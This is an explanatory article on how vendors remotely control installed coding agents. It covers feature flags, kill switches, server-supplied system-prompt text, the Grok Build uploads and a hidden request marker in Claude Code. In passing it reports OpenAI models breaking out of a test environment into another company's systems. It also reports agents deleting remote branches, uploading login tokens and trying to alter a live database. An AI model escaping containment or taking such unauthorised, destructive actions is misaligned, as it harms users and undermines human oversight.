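# Remote kill switches and unannounced configuration changes in AI agents

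## How a vendor can change an agent already installed on a user's machine

Companies that make software usually keep some control over it after a customer installs it. They can send an update, change a setting from their own servers, switch off a function or close the customer's account. Makers of e-book readers, web browsers and security software used such controls long before AI agents existed. A *kill switch* is a remote control that stops one function, one version, one account or a whole product. An unannounced configuration change is harder to notice because the program keeps working, though differently, and the company does not tell the user.

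Remote kill switches and unannounced configuration changes now affect AI agents, particularly coding agents. A *coding agent* is an AI program that reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine, directed by a language model, the kind of AI system that also powers chatbots. A chatbot returns text that the user has to copy and apply, while an agent applies the changes itself. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, works in a loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to fix failing tests, for which the agent might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. The result of each step goes back to the model, which picks the next step.

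### What runs where

The part of the agent that the user installs is the *client*. Anthropic describes it as a harness that gives the model file access, runs commands, checks permissions and keeps the agent loop going. The model runs on a server, so every prompt and answer crosses the network, as Anthropic's *Data usage* explains. The vendor's servers also hold the customer's account and the settings that the client fetches.

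The Claude Code client can work in the project folder where the user starts it, access files elsewhere with permission, and run any command the user could type. The client enforces *permission rules*, which determine which of these actions the agent may take without asking.

In Anthropic's auto mode, part of the decision about what the agent may do on a laptop happens elsewhere. A classifier (a model that picks out risky actions) reviews most actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic, the client either sends its own requests to a classifier model or leaves the review to the server.

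### The four routes

A vendor can change an installed agent by releasing a new version or by changing its remote configuration, the text in its system prompt, or the model and account behind it.

| Route | How soon it acts | Version number | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| New release | At the next start after the download; later for people who update by hand | New | The number, and any release notes |
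| Remote configuration | Seconds to about an hour, or the next session | Unchanged | A function appears, disappears or behaves differently |
| System prompt text | As fast as whatever carries it | New only if the text ships in a release | Often just a change in the model's behaviour |
| Model or account access | Typically at the next request | Unchanged for the client | Another model name, an error, or different answers |

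A *release* is a new numbered version of the client, which the vendor delivers as an update. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks for updates at startup and periodically while it runs, downloads and installs them in the background, and runs the new version from the next start. Updates don't require the user's approval each time, but the user can detect them with a one-line command that prints the version number. Users can also delay updates through a "stable" channel, which serves versions about a week old and skips those with major regressions, or block them altogether with a setting. Copies installed through package managers such as Homebrew need a manual upgrade by default. Anthropic publishes signed checksums for each recent release, so anyone can verify that the program file on disk is the one the company issued. Outsiders can keep that file and compare it with the next one, which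 makes releases the easiest of the four routes to audit.

*Remote configuration* is a set of values that the installed client fetches from a server and that change its behaviour without a new release. These values are usually *feature flags*, each of which turns one function on or off, or picks a variant, for some or all users. The code for both behaviours is usually already on the user's disk, so a flag can switch between them without installing anything or changing the version number.

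Claude Code turns on some of its functions through remote flags that it fetches. Anthropic's *Environment variables* lists the sessions that skip the fetch. These include most sessions that run through another company's cloud, such as Amazon Bedrock, and sessions in which the user has turned off *telemetry*, the usage and error data that the client sends to the vendor. In these sessions, the client uses defaults built into its code, and several functions are unavailable. A user who turns off telemetry for privacy therefore also opts out of remote flags, perhaps without meaning to.

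A function that depends on a flag may be absent in the first session after an installation or upgrade, because the client fetches the flags during that session and applies them in the next. In at least some 2026 versions, this also affected permissions. On certain plans, the same version could start its first session in manual mode, where the agent asks before it edits files or runs commands, and its second in auto mode, where the classifier handles most of those approvals.

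Vendors also rarely give a new value to everyone at once. In a *staged rollout*, they send a change to a small share of users first and then to more. GrowthBook's *Feature Flags*, from a company that sells flag software, describes a typical sequence: the vendor's own staff, then 1%, 5%, 25% and 100% of users. At least one Claude Code function, a cache that delays connections to outside tools until the agent needs them, has stayed off unless a gradual rollout enabled it for the user's account. Two colleagues with the same version number can therefore have differently configured agents.

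The *system prompt* is the set of instructions that the client or vendor gives the model before the user's request. Claude Code also adds text alongside the user's messages as it works. Anthropic notes that if the agent follows a rule the user never wrote, such as adding a co-author line when it saves changes, the rule may have come from this added text. Users can turn some of it off and run a command to see what is taking up space in the model's working context.

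Unlike a flag, added text leaves the permission rules unchanged and affects what the model attempts within them. The model may follow the text inconsistently or lose track of it in a long conversation. How quickly the text takes effect depends on how the vendor delivers it. Text inside a release arrives with the release, text in a fetched value arrives like any other remote configuration, and text that the vendor adds on its own servers applies to the next request without being stored on the user's disk. A talk at an AI Engineer conference (2026) made the related point that a single on/off value cannot describe all the ways an agent changes, and it listed prompts first among them.

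Finally, a vendor can change an agent through the model it uses or the user's account. When Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic's service, it automatically redirects requests for two older models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, to the current Opus version unless the user opts out. On Amazon's and Google's clouds, if an account loses access to a model during a session, the client switches to an older one by default, but Anthropic offers a setting that makes the request fail instead. These opt-outs cover only changes that the client makes. No local setting can keep a model running after the vendor withdraws it or reopen a closed account, so an agent can stop working even though the installed client hasn't changed.

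### Who can stop what

Engineers tend to use "kill switch" in a narrow sense. Casalboni (2026), in *How should I implement a kill switch for a critical production feature?*, defines it as a feature flag that exists only to turn off some behaviour without deploying new code. Casalboni works for Unleash, another seller of flag software, and the definition fits that product. It covers only switches that stop a function, which cause the least disruption because the rest of the agent keeps running.

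A version switch makes the client refuse to start if its version number falls outside a permitted range. This suits a fault in the code, but a minimum-version rule does not end sessions that are already running, and Anthropic's *Managed settings* warns that a session left open for weeks can lag behind a rollout. An account switch cuts off one customer or organisation, whatever version they run. A product-wide switch cuts off every user, including those the original problem did not affect.

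The vendor can hold any of these switches, and an employer can hold some of them through *managed settings*, which an organisation's administrator imposes on its members' clients. Google's *Enterprise Admin Controls* lets administrators of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, disable extensions and connections to outside tool servers, and users cannot override this. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* lets administrators of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fix individual feature flags, for instance to remove the agent's ability to operate the computer's screen and applications. An employer can install such rules directly on its machines or set them in the vendor's console, in which case they pass through the vendor's servers.

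Governments also mostly act through the vendor. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a leading AI developer to slow or shut down a model, and would require the developer to maintain the technical means to do so. *The AI Kill Switch you actually need* (Casalboni, 2026) distinguishes this legal power from the flags that ordinary software firms can build. A few days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A flag can only stop behaviour that passes through it, and Casalboni concedes, against the commercial interest of a flag seller, that no simple flag would have stopped this incident.

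### When the client cannot reach the server

A remote switch needs a network connection, which laptops can lose. Clients therefore *cache* remote configuration, storing the last values they fetched and using them until new ones arrive. Codex signs its stored copy of an employer's rules, gives it an expiry date and checks that the copy belongs to the user who is signed in. Without protections like these, a user could edit the file or keep using an old one indefinitely.

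If the fetch fails, the client can *fail open*, carrying on without the expected configuration, or *fail closed*, stopping instead. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, Claude Code fails open by default for employers' rules. It continues with the cached rules, or without the server's rules if the machine has never fetched any. Even when the network is fine, a first session may start before the fetch finishes, leaving a short period without the restrictions. An employer can require the client to fail closed, and Anthropic can impose a similar requirement on some business accounts.

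A client that fails open may keep using a function that somebody has urgently switched off, and blocking one server address may be enough to cause this. If clients fail closed, an outage at the vendor becomes an outage for every customer, and Anthropic tells employers to check that their networks can reach its server before they choose this option. Casalboni advises making "off" the safe default for kill switches and keeping the switch working when other systems fail. That advice is sound for an optional function, but harder to apply when the switch turns off the program a developer needs for the day's work.

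### Speed, and what else travels by the same route

The basic case for acting remotely is speed. Suppose a vendor discovers that a function in its agent is deleting users' files.

Suppose, for illustration, that each client polls the server once an hour, at a time unrelated to when the vendor changes a setting to disable a faulty function. Clients then get the change after 30 minutes on average and 60 at most. If the vendor instead ships a corrected release, and half of the remaining users install it each day, the share still exposed after *d* days is (1/2)^*d*. After three days, 12,500 out of 100,000 users would still have the faulty function. If the share falls smoothly at this rate, the average wait for the release is 1/ln 2 days, or about 35 hours, which is some seventy times the average for polling.

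The hourly interval is the one Anthropic gives for refreshing employers' settings in running sessions. Flags may refresh on another schedule, and Unleash offers a streaming service that delivers them in real time. The installation rate is invented, and automatic updates could well be faster. The calculation also counts only clients that are running and connected, and some settings take effect only after a restart. Still, the gap is large enough to allow for considerable error in the assumptions.

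A bad configuration value can reach every client within the same hour as a good one. Casalboni supports the case for remote switches with two outages from 2025. One, at Google Cloud, followed a change that no flag protected. The other lasted five hours at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which afterwards promised more global kill switches. But the Cloudflare outage itself followed a configuration update. Staged rollout limits that risk, though vendors are most tempted to skip the stages in an emergency.

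A vendor can also deliberately make changes that the user would refuse. The client cannot distinguish a repair from a commercial experiment, or from a new default that sends more data to the vendor, if each arrives as a valid value from the right server. In many programs such a change is an annoyance, but it can do more harm in a coding agent, which works with the user's own access to files and commands. A developer's machine often holds passwords and access keys for other systems. OpenAI's sample rules for administrators forbid Codex to read `.env` files and the `.ssh` folder, two of the usual places to keep them. A remote change that lets the agent do more without asking could expose the user's files and credentials, and the user might learn of the change only from what the agent did next.

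One Claude Code setting turns off automatic updates, telemetry and the fetching of feature flags together. A user who chooses it also stops receiving fixes automatically, and the vendor can still change the model.

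## Claude Code's remote feature flags and off switches

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, which let outsiders see how the company controls the client from its servers. Version 2.1.88 included a file that Anthropic's developers use for debugging. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, the file pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 source files on the company's cloud storage. The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the leak, and within hours people had copied the code across GitHub and begun analyzing it.

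Anthropic told Axios that the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. It called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and promised measures to prevent another, though this was the second such leak in just over a year. linear.gg's *What the Claude Code Source Tells Us About Trust*, a blog post from the same day, accepts that explanation. The build tool Anthropic uses generates such debugging files by default.

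The leaked code is a snapshot of one version. It can show what the client would do if it received a particular value from Anthropic's servers, but the values did not leak. The account of the code below relies on analysts' published readings of it. Anthropic's documentation, which has since reached version 2.1.319, is a better guide to how the client works now.

### How the flags reach the client

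Claude Code's feature flags run on GrowthBook's software. According to linear.gg, the service can return different values for different accounts, organisations or experimental groups. *Transparency & Trust*, another analysis of version 2.1.88, reports that Claude Code fetches these values at startup, so Anthropic's changes take effect the next time the user starts it. Between fetches, the client uses its cached values, or its built-in defaults if it has none.

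If that account of the timing is right, a flag is a slow way to turn off a feature in an emergency for anyone who leaves a session open for days. The hourly polling that linear.gg describes applies only to managed settings.

Many of the flags in the leaked code cannot be switched remotely. *Analytics & Telemetry*, a guide to the code, explains that Anthropic sets most of them when it builds a release. The build tool replaces each of these flags with true or false and deletes the code behind the false ones, so a server cannot turn those functions on in the public client. *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* counts 89 build-time flags, which guard functions not yet open to all users. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios of dozens of flags for functions that look finished but are unreleased, such as an assistant that keeps working while the user is idle. Anthropic cannot remotely turn on any of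 these functions that the build removed.

Published counts of the flags that the client fetches range from "over 25" in linear.gg to 757 in *Transparency & Trust*. The larger figure covers every name in the code that begins with `tengu_`, the project's internal codename, so it is not a count of flags. *Transparency & Trust* gives the same number for the types of telemetry event that the client reports.

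### What each switch would stop

linear.gg counts six or more remotely operable kill switches. The table adds fast mode, a quicker way of running the model, which Anthropic's documentation covers.

| Switch | Named by | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Permission bypass | linear.gg, *Transparency & Trust* | The mode in which the agent acts almost entirely without asking |
| Auto mode | linear.gg | Automatic approval by the classifier; another value makes the mode opt-in |
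| Agent teams ("swarms") | linear.gg | Several agents working together on a task |
| Voice | linear.gg | Spoken input |
| Maximum version | linear.gg | Versions above a ceiling |
| Analytics | linear.gg | The client's reporting of usage data |
| Fast mode | Anthropic | Fast mode, for organisations that have it disabled |

Most of these would remove a convenience and leave the agent running. The first two matter more, because they determine how often a person sees an action before it happens. Anthropic has practical reasons to want them. According to linear.gg's summary of the company's incident logs, agents have deleted remote branches of a code project after a vague instruction, uploaded login tokens to a computing cluster and tried to alter a live database. If a new version made such accidents common in bypass mode, Anthropic could remove the mode without waiting for every user to update.

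The auto mode controls are harder to interpret. One flag sets whether the mode is enabled, opt-in or disabled, and another, `tengu_transcript_classifier`, sets whether the classifier is active. Switching off the classifier would tighten the agent's controls if it also removed auto mode, because the user would go back to approving actions by hand, but would loosen them if auto mode continued without the classifier's review. linear.gg does not establish which happens.

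The name of the version switch, `tengu_max_version_config`, suggests that it sets a maximum version, which would keep users off a faulty new release. The post does not explain whether a client above that maximum refuses to start or only stops updating. The analysts' lists contain no matching switch for a minimum version, although employers can set one through managed settings.

Fast mode differs from the others because Anthropic's servers also enforce the decision, so enforcement does not depend on the client obeying a switch. The client checks whether the mode is available, and users whose network blocks this check can tell the client to treat a failed check as a yes, which implies that a failed check disables the mode by default. According to Anthropic, skipping the check altogether does not help if the organisation has disabled fast mode, because the server still rejects the request.

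### "Any user's behavior without consent"

linear.gg quotes an analysis of the leak that concluded that "GrowthBook flags can change any user's behavior without consent." linear.gg finds this phrasing "a bit loaded" and makes a narrower claim, that Anthropic can change which safety functions are active and how the client classifies dangerous commands, for one user or a whole organisation, without a new release or any action by the developer.

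Remote flags can't change Claude Code's behavior for every user, because some sessions never fetch them. A flag can also only select something that the release already contains or supply a value that the code is written to accept. Within these limits, flags can still change a lot. *Transparency & Trust* found flags that switch between three ways of summarising a long conversation when it no longer fits in the model's working context, and an experiment can also select a shorter system prompt.

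linear.gg argues further that a user's permission rules are only "inputs to a system", since the classifier that decides whether a command runs is under Anthropic's remote control. Its own description of the permission checks supports a weaker conclusion. A list of safe tools, the user's rules and some defaults for files inside the project handle certain actions, and the classifier judges everything else. None of the switches in the table cancels a user's rule against a particular action. Anthropic can shift the treatment of the actions that no rule covers, which in auto mode may be most of what the agent does.

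The post's author promotes Rampart, a tool that enforces fixed rules outside the agent, and so benefits if readers distrust the built-in controls. The author still treats the trade-off fairly, acknowledging that a classifier can catch an agent drifting from its task in ways that a fixed rule would miss.

Anthropic does not let settings files control some dangerous options. One such option removes the last prompt before a destructive delete in bypass mode. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ignores this option in a settings file and applies it only if somebody sets it in the environment that launches the program. Anthropic does not make the same promise about feature flags in its documentation, but the restriction shows that a vendor can reserve particular decisions for the person at the machine.

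The client applies new flag values without asking the user. linear.gg mentions a dialog that makes the user accept a risky change or quit, but *Transparency & Trust* shows that this dialog is part of managed settings, so it covers changes from an employer. Users can only keep fetching flags or stop fetching them altogether. *Transparency & Trust* accepts that most of the mechanisms have defensible purposes, but objects that users cannot easily see which flags are active or learn that they are part of an experiment.

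So a narrower version of the quoted claim is true. If a user connects directly to Anthropic and keeps the default settings, the company can choose among behaviours already in the release without asking that user or announcing the choice.

### How Anthropic has used its flags

The analysts read code, which shows what a switch could do. Neither linear.gg nor *Transparency & Trust* reports a case of Anthropic remotely disabling bypass mode or blocking a version, and the uses Anthropic itself documents are much less drastic.

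One flag concerns a timer that closes the connection if no part of the model's answer arrives for long enough, so that the client doesn't wait forever. Before version 2.1.196, Anthropic's servers controlled whether the timer was on for users who connected directly and had not set it themselves. It was off on other providers. Anthropic says it is on by default everywhere from 2.1.196. When an answer stalled, two people with the same older version and the same settings could therefore have seen different results, with one getting an error and the other waiting endlessly.

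The second is the cache that delays connections to outside tools until the agent needs them. Anthropic first had it on by default. In version 2.1.238, the company turned it off by default, cut the maximum age of a cached entry from 24 hours to 4, and let a gradual rollout turn it back on account by account. Anthropic gives no reason for the reversal, but it appears to have released the cache too widely and then tried again more carefully. Users can override the rollout with a local setting that keeps the cache on or off.

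Users' own impressions are weaker evidence. In a comment on Trevor's *Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code*, a shorter copy of the linear.gg post, a developer who runs more than ten scheduled agents said the classifier's sensitivity had shifted without any change to the local configuration. The developer attributed this to the flags, but the shifts came between versions, so ordinary release changes would explain them equally well.

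Anthropic can also alter the classifier without using flags. In sessions where its server reviews the agent's actions, the company can change the review there without changing any value on the user's machine. Since the leak, it has also given users more control. According to Anthropic, from version 2.1.302 users can choose the model for the classifier requests that the client sends itself, and another setting moves the review from the server back to the client's own requests.

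### Turning off telemetry also turns off the flags

A user can stop Claude Code from fetching flags and still keep telemetry by setting `DISABLE_GROWTHBOOK`, but cannot stop telemetry and keep fetching flags, because `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` stops both. Anthropic lists `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` among the settings that end flag fetching, though *Transparency & Trust* describes it as stopping only usage analytics. The link is easy to miss because Anthropic recommends the variable on its *Data usage* page to people who want to opt out, without mentioning the flags.

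Users can also opt out by accident. Any non-empty value of `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` turns off both telemetry and flags, even 0, which a user might set to keep telemetry on. According to Anthropic, setting the similar variable `DO_NOT_TRACK` to 0 does not turn telemetry off.

Anthropic lists thirteen things that stop working when the client does not fetch flags. Several are optional extras, such as Remote Control (steering a session from another device) and commenting on documents the agent publishes. Others change the agent's default behavior. On the Pro, Max and Team plans, for example, sessions can no longer start in auto mode by default, so a user who turns off flag fetching for privacy gets a more cautious agent.

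Claude Code connects to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Some tools describe their inputs in a form that Anthropic's service rejects. When Claude Code receives its feature flags, it leaves those tools out. Without the flags, it sends the faulty description anyway, and the whole request fails with an error that identifies the tool only by its position in the list. The code for this protection is already installed on the user's machine, but it stays inactive for users who have turned off telemetry.

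The other is a security check. When a user signs in to an outside tool, a newer version of the client's MCP software verifies who issued the response and stops the sign-in if the issuer doesn't match. The older version lacks this check. In the releases that the list of thirteen covers, Anthropic gave the older software to anyone who was not fetching flags, unless they selected the newer one by hand. A later edition of the reference lists the newer software as the default from certain versions, so the gap may have closed.

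Anthropic's description implies that turning off telemetry also disconnects the user from any emergency switch delivered as a flag, because a client that does not fetch flags cannot learn that one has changed. This is an inference, since Anthropic's list of lost functions never mentions kill switches. The practical effect depends on each flag's built-in default. Remote Control is unavailable without flags, so a user who has opted out is as safe from a fault in it as if Anthropic had switched it off. Bypass mode probably works the other way round, since the name of its flag, `tengu_disable_bypass_permissions_mode`, suggests that the mode stays available until a value arrives to disable it. If so, a user who has opted out would keep the mode even if Anthropic had urgently withdrawn it from everybody else.

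Other controls would still work for that user. `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` does not turn off automatic updates, so the user would still receive a corrected release unless they had also blocked updates. Anthropic could also refuse requests at its servers. Customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds mostly do not fetch flags either, so Anthropic could hardly rely on flags alone in a serious emergency.

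The link has also affected what people pay. The model's provider can store the processed form of a conversation, which makes the next request cheaper. Claude Code used experiments to decide whether to store it for five minutes or an hour. *Claude Code Prompt Caching* explains that with telemetry off, the client fell back to its built-in default of five minutes. If a developer returns after ten minutes to a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers charge, the service has to process all of them again. With one-hour storage, it can reuse them at about a tenth of the price, based on the 90% discount that *Transparency & Trust* reports. One-hour storage costs more to create, however, and *Claude Code Prompt Caching* expects only small net savings from the experiments.

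Version 2.1.108 fixed the telemetry problem, according to *Claude Code's 1-Hour Prompt Cache Upgrade*, a podcast episode from The Claude Code Changelog. Anthropic documents a setting, available since version 2.1.242, that lets users choose the storage time themselves. Users who know about it no longer depend on an experiment.

There are reasons to tie feature flags to data sharing. When a client requests flags, the vendor learns that it is running, and a service that tailors values to accounts and organisations has to know which account is asking. Someone who has asked not to be tracked might reasonably object to this. The vendor also learns little from an experiment if the client reports no results. These arguments apply much more to experiments than to repairs, but Claude Code sends both through the same fetch. Mozilla's Firefox browser tied repairs to data sharing in a similar way in 2019.

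### What other vendors document

Cline, an open-source coding agent, separates telemetry from feature flags. A user can turn telemetry off, but the client still contacts the company's servers to check feature flags, according to Cline's telemetry page. An urgent flag can therefore reach people who share no usage data, but a user who wants no remote changes needs another way to prevent them. Cline also discloses that, in the editor VS Code, it still reports that a user has turned its telemetry off, unless the editor's own telemetry is off too.

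OpenAI and xAI document flags mainly as something for administrators to control. OpenAI lets an organisation fix individual flags in Codex. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers the same for its coding agent, Grok Build, in *Enterprise Deployments*. Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that tracks changes to xAI's products, recorded a copy of xAI's documentation in June. According to that copy, values that an administrator pins in a system file override both the user's own configuration and "remote settings". That wording confirms that xAI had a remote channel into the client and that organisations could block parts of it.

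Individual users got less help. xAI's *Reference*, a long list of the client's variables and configuration values, includes one that suppresses automatic updates but none that turns off telemetry, uploads or remote settings. Tech Dev Notes did record settings for telemetry and `trace_upload`, but what `trace_upload` controlled was not clear until July 2026.

### The Grok Build uploads

In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, the pseudonymous researcher cereblab (2026) recorded and decrypted the network traffic of version 0.2.93 of the Grok Build client. Files in the test project contained unique markers so that any text leaving the machine could be traced to its source. The researcher told the agent to reply "OK" and not to open any files, but the client uploaded the whole project, including its change history. The researcher rebuilt the project from the captured upload and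 found the marker from a file that the agent had been told not to open. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

A larger test showed that the model had not needed the data. On a 12-gigabyte project of random files, requests to the model totaled 192 kilobytes, while a separate storage channel carried 5.1 gigabytes before cereblab stopped recording. Every coding agent that uses a remote model has to send it some code, but in cereblab's comparison neither Claude Code nor Codex uploaded a whole project, according to The Hacker News (2026). Google's Gemini made no such upload while idle, but a usage limit cut short its test on a realistic task.

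cereblab repeated the test with Grok Build's "Improve the model" setting turned off, and the client still uploaded the data. xAI's server was still sending the client `trace_upload_enabled: true`. That remote value controlled whether the client sent the data, while the user's setting governed whether xAI could train on it. cereblab did not show that xAI had trained on any of the data, and did not test every possible configuration to see whether one would have prevented the upload.

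Hyrax's *Grok Build CLI Uploaded Your Entire Git Repo to xAI* (2026) dates the release of the findings to 10 July. By 13 July the uploads had stopped, and cereblab recorded none in six more runs of the same version. The server now returned `trace_upload_enabled: false` and a new instruction, `disable_codebase_upload: true`, which another developer, Peter Dedene, saw on a different account. This worked well as an emergency repair, since it took about three days from publication and users did not have to install anything.

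xAI gave users poor notice. The Hacker News reports that the company responded with posts on the social network X, but published no security advisory and added no entry to the client's change log. Musk promised that xAI would delete everything it had received. xAI pointed individual users to the `/privacy` command, but when cereblab tested it, the command controlled how long xAI keeps data and did not block what the client sends. As of 15 July, Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, had seen no official explanation for the uploads. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) reports that on 28 July xAI added a Grok Build section to its security FAQ, covering data retention, the privacy commands and a consent screen.

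xAI could also have reversed the repair and resumed the uploads without a new release. An analysis of the later version 0.2.99, which The Hacker News cites, found that the client still contained the upload code and that only the server's value kept it from running. xAI published the client's source code in mid-July, so outsiders can now check what the program does with each value it receives, but xAI still sets the value from its server.

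If Grok Build had followed Claude Code's rule and stopped fetching remote values whenever a user turned off telemetry, and if its built-in default had been to upload, the users most careful about their privacy would not have received the remote change that ended the uploads. They would have kept sending their projects to xAI until they installed a corrected release.

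## Unannounced changes to what Claude Code tells its model

A user may notice when a feature flag removes a function, but after a change to the system prompt, the user sees only that the agent asks fewer questions or takes a different approach. In 2026, Claude Code users found several changes to the text the client sends its model, mostly by searching the installed program.

### Text from the server in version 2.1.150

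The developer matheusmoreira edits the system prompt inside the Claude Code program, and at each upgrade has Claude take the new version apart and look for prompts worth changing. *Tell HN* (2026), a post by matheusmoreira on the forum Hacker News, reports that one of these checks in May 2026 revealed that version 2.1.150 could fetch text from Anthropic's servers and add it to the system prompt.

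The client could get the text in two ways. It requested it from an Anthropic address at startup and saved the response to disk, and it also read a feature flag, `tengu_heron_brook`, which it refreshed every 60 seconds. Any text it received became a section of the system prompt, next to the instructions that ship with the program. Earlier versions had a slot for this section, but the code behind it always returned nothing. matheusmoreira went back through the versions to find where that changed, and published commands anyone can use to download version 2.1.150 and look for the same code.

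The release therefore added a slot for text, which remote configuration would supply. Anyone with the program file can work out the choices behind an ordinary flag, but this value is free text, so Anthropic could write an instruction months after the release and anyone inspecting the file would see only the slot. The 60-second refresh also picks up changes much faster than the startup fetch that analysts found in version 2.1.88, although matheusmoreira does not establish whether a new value reaches a conversation already under way.

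The release note for 2.1.150 read "Internal infrastructure improvements (no user-facing changes)", which matheusmoreira calls quite the understatement. The note may have been true that day if the slot was still empty, and the post quotes no text sent through it. But any instructions Anthropic sent later would not need a release, so they would not get a release note.

Issue 62061 on Claude Code's public GitHub tracker is about this mechanism, and one of the maintainers replied there. *Should Your Company Still Use Claude Code?*, an essay for companies deciding whether to allow the agent, summarises the reply: the team sometimes tests changes to the system prompt to judge quality and avoid regressions. There is a decent case for this, because nobody can tell from reading a new instruction how a model will respond to it across thousands of projects, and trying it on some sessions first is ordinary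 staged rollout. But a user in such a test cannot tell whether an odd result came from the changed prompt or from a badly worded request.

The maintainer offered two opt-outs. The broader one, `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC=1`, also stops automatic updates and telemetry, and matheusmoreira's checks suggested that it blocked the remote text. The other, `DISABLE_GROWTHBOOK=1`, might not block text delivered by the startup request, which does not appear to go through the flag service. Matheusmoreira planned to use both. With either setting, a user who wants to refuse prompt experiments has to give up everything else that depends on flags. A third switch, `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS`, which Anthropic announced in its release notes on 6 November, is no more selective.

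Users who want to read the added text rather than block it can have Claude Code log its raw requests to the model. This logging is off by default, and the essay warns that the logs contain the full conversation, which may include source code and private data.

### What an instruction can and cannot override

In *Claude Code Has a Remote Instruction Channel*, Antunovic writes that the channel is not a vulnerability in the traditional sense. The model reads the system prompt and proposes an action, such as running a command. The client checks the proposal against the permission rules, then runs the command, asks the user or refuses. Because the client makes this check, the prompt's wording cannot change the rules.

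Suppose a user in manual mode has forbidden the agent to read `.env` files, allowed `git commit`, which saves changes to the project's history, and left the client to ask about everything else. Suppose the server then adds a sentence telling the model to save its work often and share it with the team without checking first. The agent will try `git push`, which sends the changes to a shared server, sooner than it otherwise would. The client will still ask before a push, because no rule allows it, and will still refuse to open `.env`. But the agent will also commit more often, and the user will see no prompt for those commits because they have already allowed the command for any purpose.

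A permission rule therefore covers a kind of action, while the instructions influence when and why the agent takes it. Each rule that allows an action widens the range of behavior that only the instructions influence. Auto mode widens it further, and bypass mode further still. *Should Your Company Still Use Claude Code?* points out that Anthropic itself considers skipping permission prompts altogether unsafe in most situations. The instructions also influence behavior that the rules in this example don't cover, such as whether the agent runs the tests before reporting success or asks what an ambiguous request means.

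Permission rules have a different weak point because Anthropic writes the client that enforces them and can change what they cover in a new release. According to Anthropic's release notes, a version from 1 May extended bypass mode to changes in `.git/` folders and shell configuration files, which had still triggered a prompt until then. On 9 November, the company stopped the client from asking about actions by "mods", add-ons that Claude can write, even if the user has a rule that requires a prompt. Rules that forbid an action still apply. Anthropic announced both changes, which it could not have made through the system prompt.

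### The request marker

On 30 June 2026 another developer, Thereallo, described a change to the prompt that carried information for Anthropic and no instruction for the model. Thereallo had inspected version 2.1.196 for privacy reasons and described the change in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026). Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, in this case the line of the system prompt that gives the model today's date.

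The marker depended on `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, a variable that sets the address to which the client sends its requests. If the user had not set it, or had set it to Anthropic's own address, the client left the date line unchanged. Otherwise, the client compared the host name in the address with two lists. One held 147 domains, including those of Chinese companies, AI labs and services that resell access to Claude. The other held 11 keywords associated with AI labs, such as `deepseek` and `zhipu`. The result determined which apostrophe character the client used in "Today's".

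| Host name of the endpoint | Apostrophe |
|---|---|
| On neither list | The usual straight apostrophe (U+0027) |
| Matches a listed domain | Right single quotation mark (U+2019) |
| Contains a listed keyword | Modifier letter apostrophe (U+02BC) |
| Both | Modifier letter prime (U+02B9) |

On a computer set to Shanghai or Urumqi time, the client marked the time zone by writing the date as 2026/06/30 instead of 2026-06-30. With four possible apostrophes and two possible separators, the line had eight possible forms and could carry at most three bits of information. The form with a straight apostrophe and hyphens is identical to the unmarked line, so Anthropic could not have distinguished sessions with that form from unmarked ones by that line alone.

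Three bits put very different users in the same category, though they cannot identify a person. One entry on the domain list was `cn`, and the code counted any host name under a listed domain as a match. A company's private gateway at any address ending in `.cn` therefore produced the same mark as a known reseller. Such gateways are common, and *Should Your Company Still Use Claude Code?* cites documentation from Alibaba Cloud and another provider, Ask Sage, that describes a custom address as a standard way to connect.

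Anthropic delivered the marker in a release, so outsiders could later reconstruct it more completely than they could have reconstructed text sent from a server. The signed program file contained the code and both lists, and the client could use them without a remote value. The lists were lightly scrambled to keep them out of a plain text search, but Thereallo unscrambled and published them. According to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained*, the security researcher Adnane Khan independently confirmed the marker in versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196, and the code first appeared in 2.1.91, around 3 April.

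Analysis of the client cannot show what Anthropic did with the marks after receiving them. The security company Penligent notes that Anthropic has not documented how its servers processed them, how long it kept the data or the full range of affected versions.

### The case for keeping the marker secret

An Anthropic engineer confirmed the marker on X and called it "an experiment we launched in March", according to Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026). The marker was meant to catch unauthorised resellers and protect against *distillation*, the training of a competing model on Claude's answers. According to Agentpedia, Anthropic had accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation in February, saying they had collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

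The design fits this explanation. A mark in the prompt reaches Anthropic only if the gateway passes the prompt on to a Claude model, as a reseller's gateway does. If the client had sent the same information in a labelled field, a reseller could have deleted or forged it as soon as the release notes came out. A reseller wouldn't remove odd punctuation without knowing to look for it, and this marker seems to have lasted about three months.

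Thereallo accepts that purpose and calls the marker "not a malicious feature", but objects to hiding it in a program that can read a developer's files and run commands. Thereallo says Anthropic could instead have used a documented field, published its policy or put the check in the release notes. Thereallo also argues that serious abusers could evade the marker by changing a host name or time zone, so it would mostly catch ordinary developers with unusual set-ups. This argument is weaker, because a reseller has no reason to evade a check it has not discovered.

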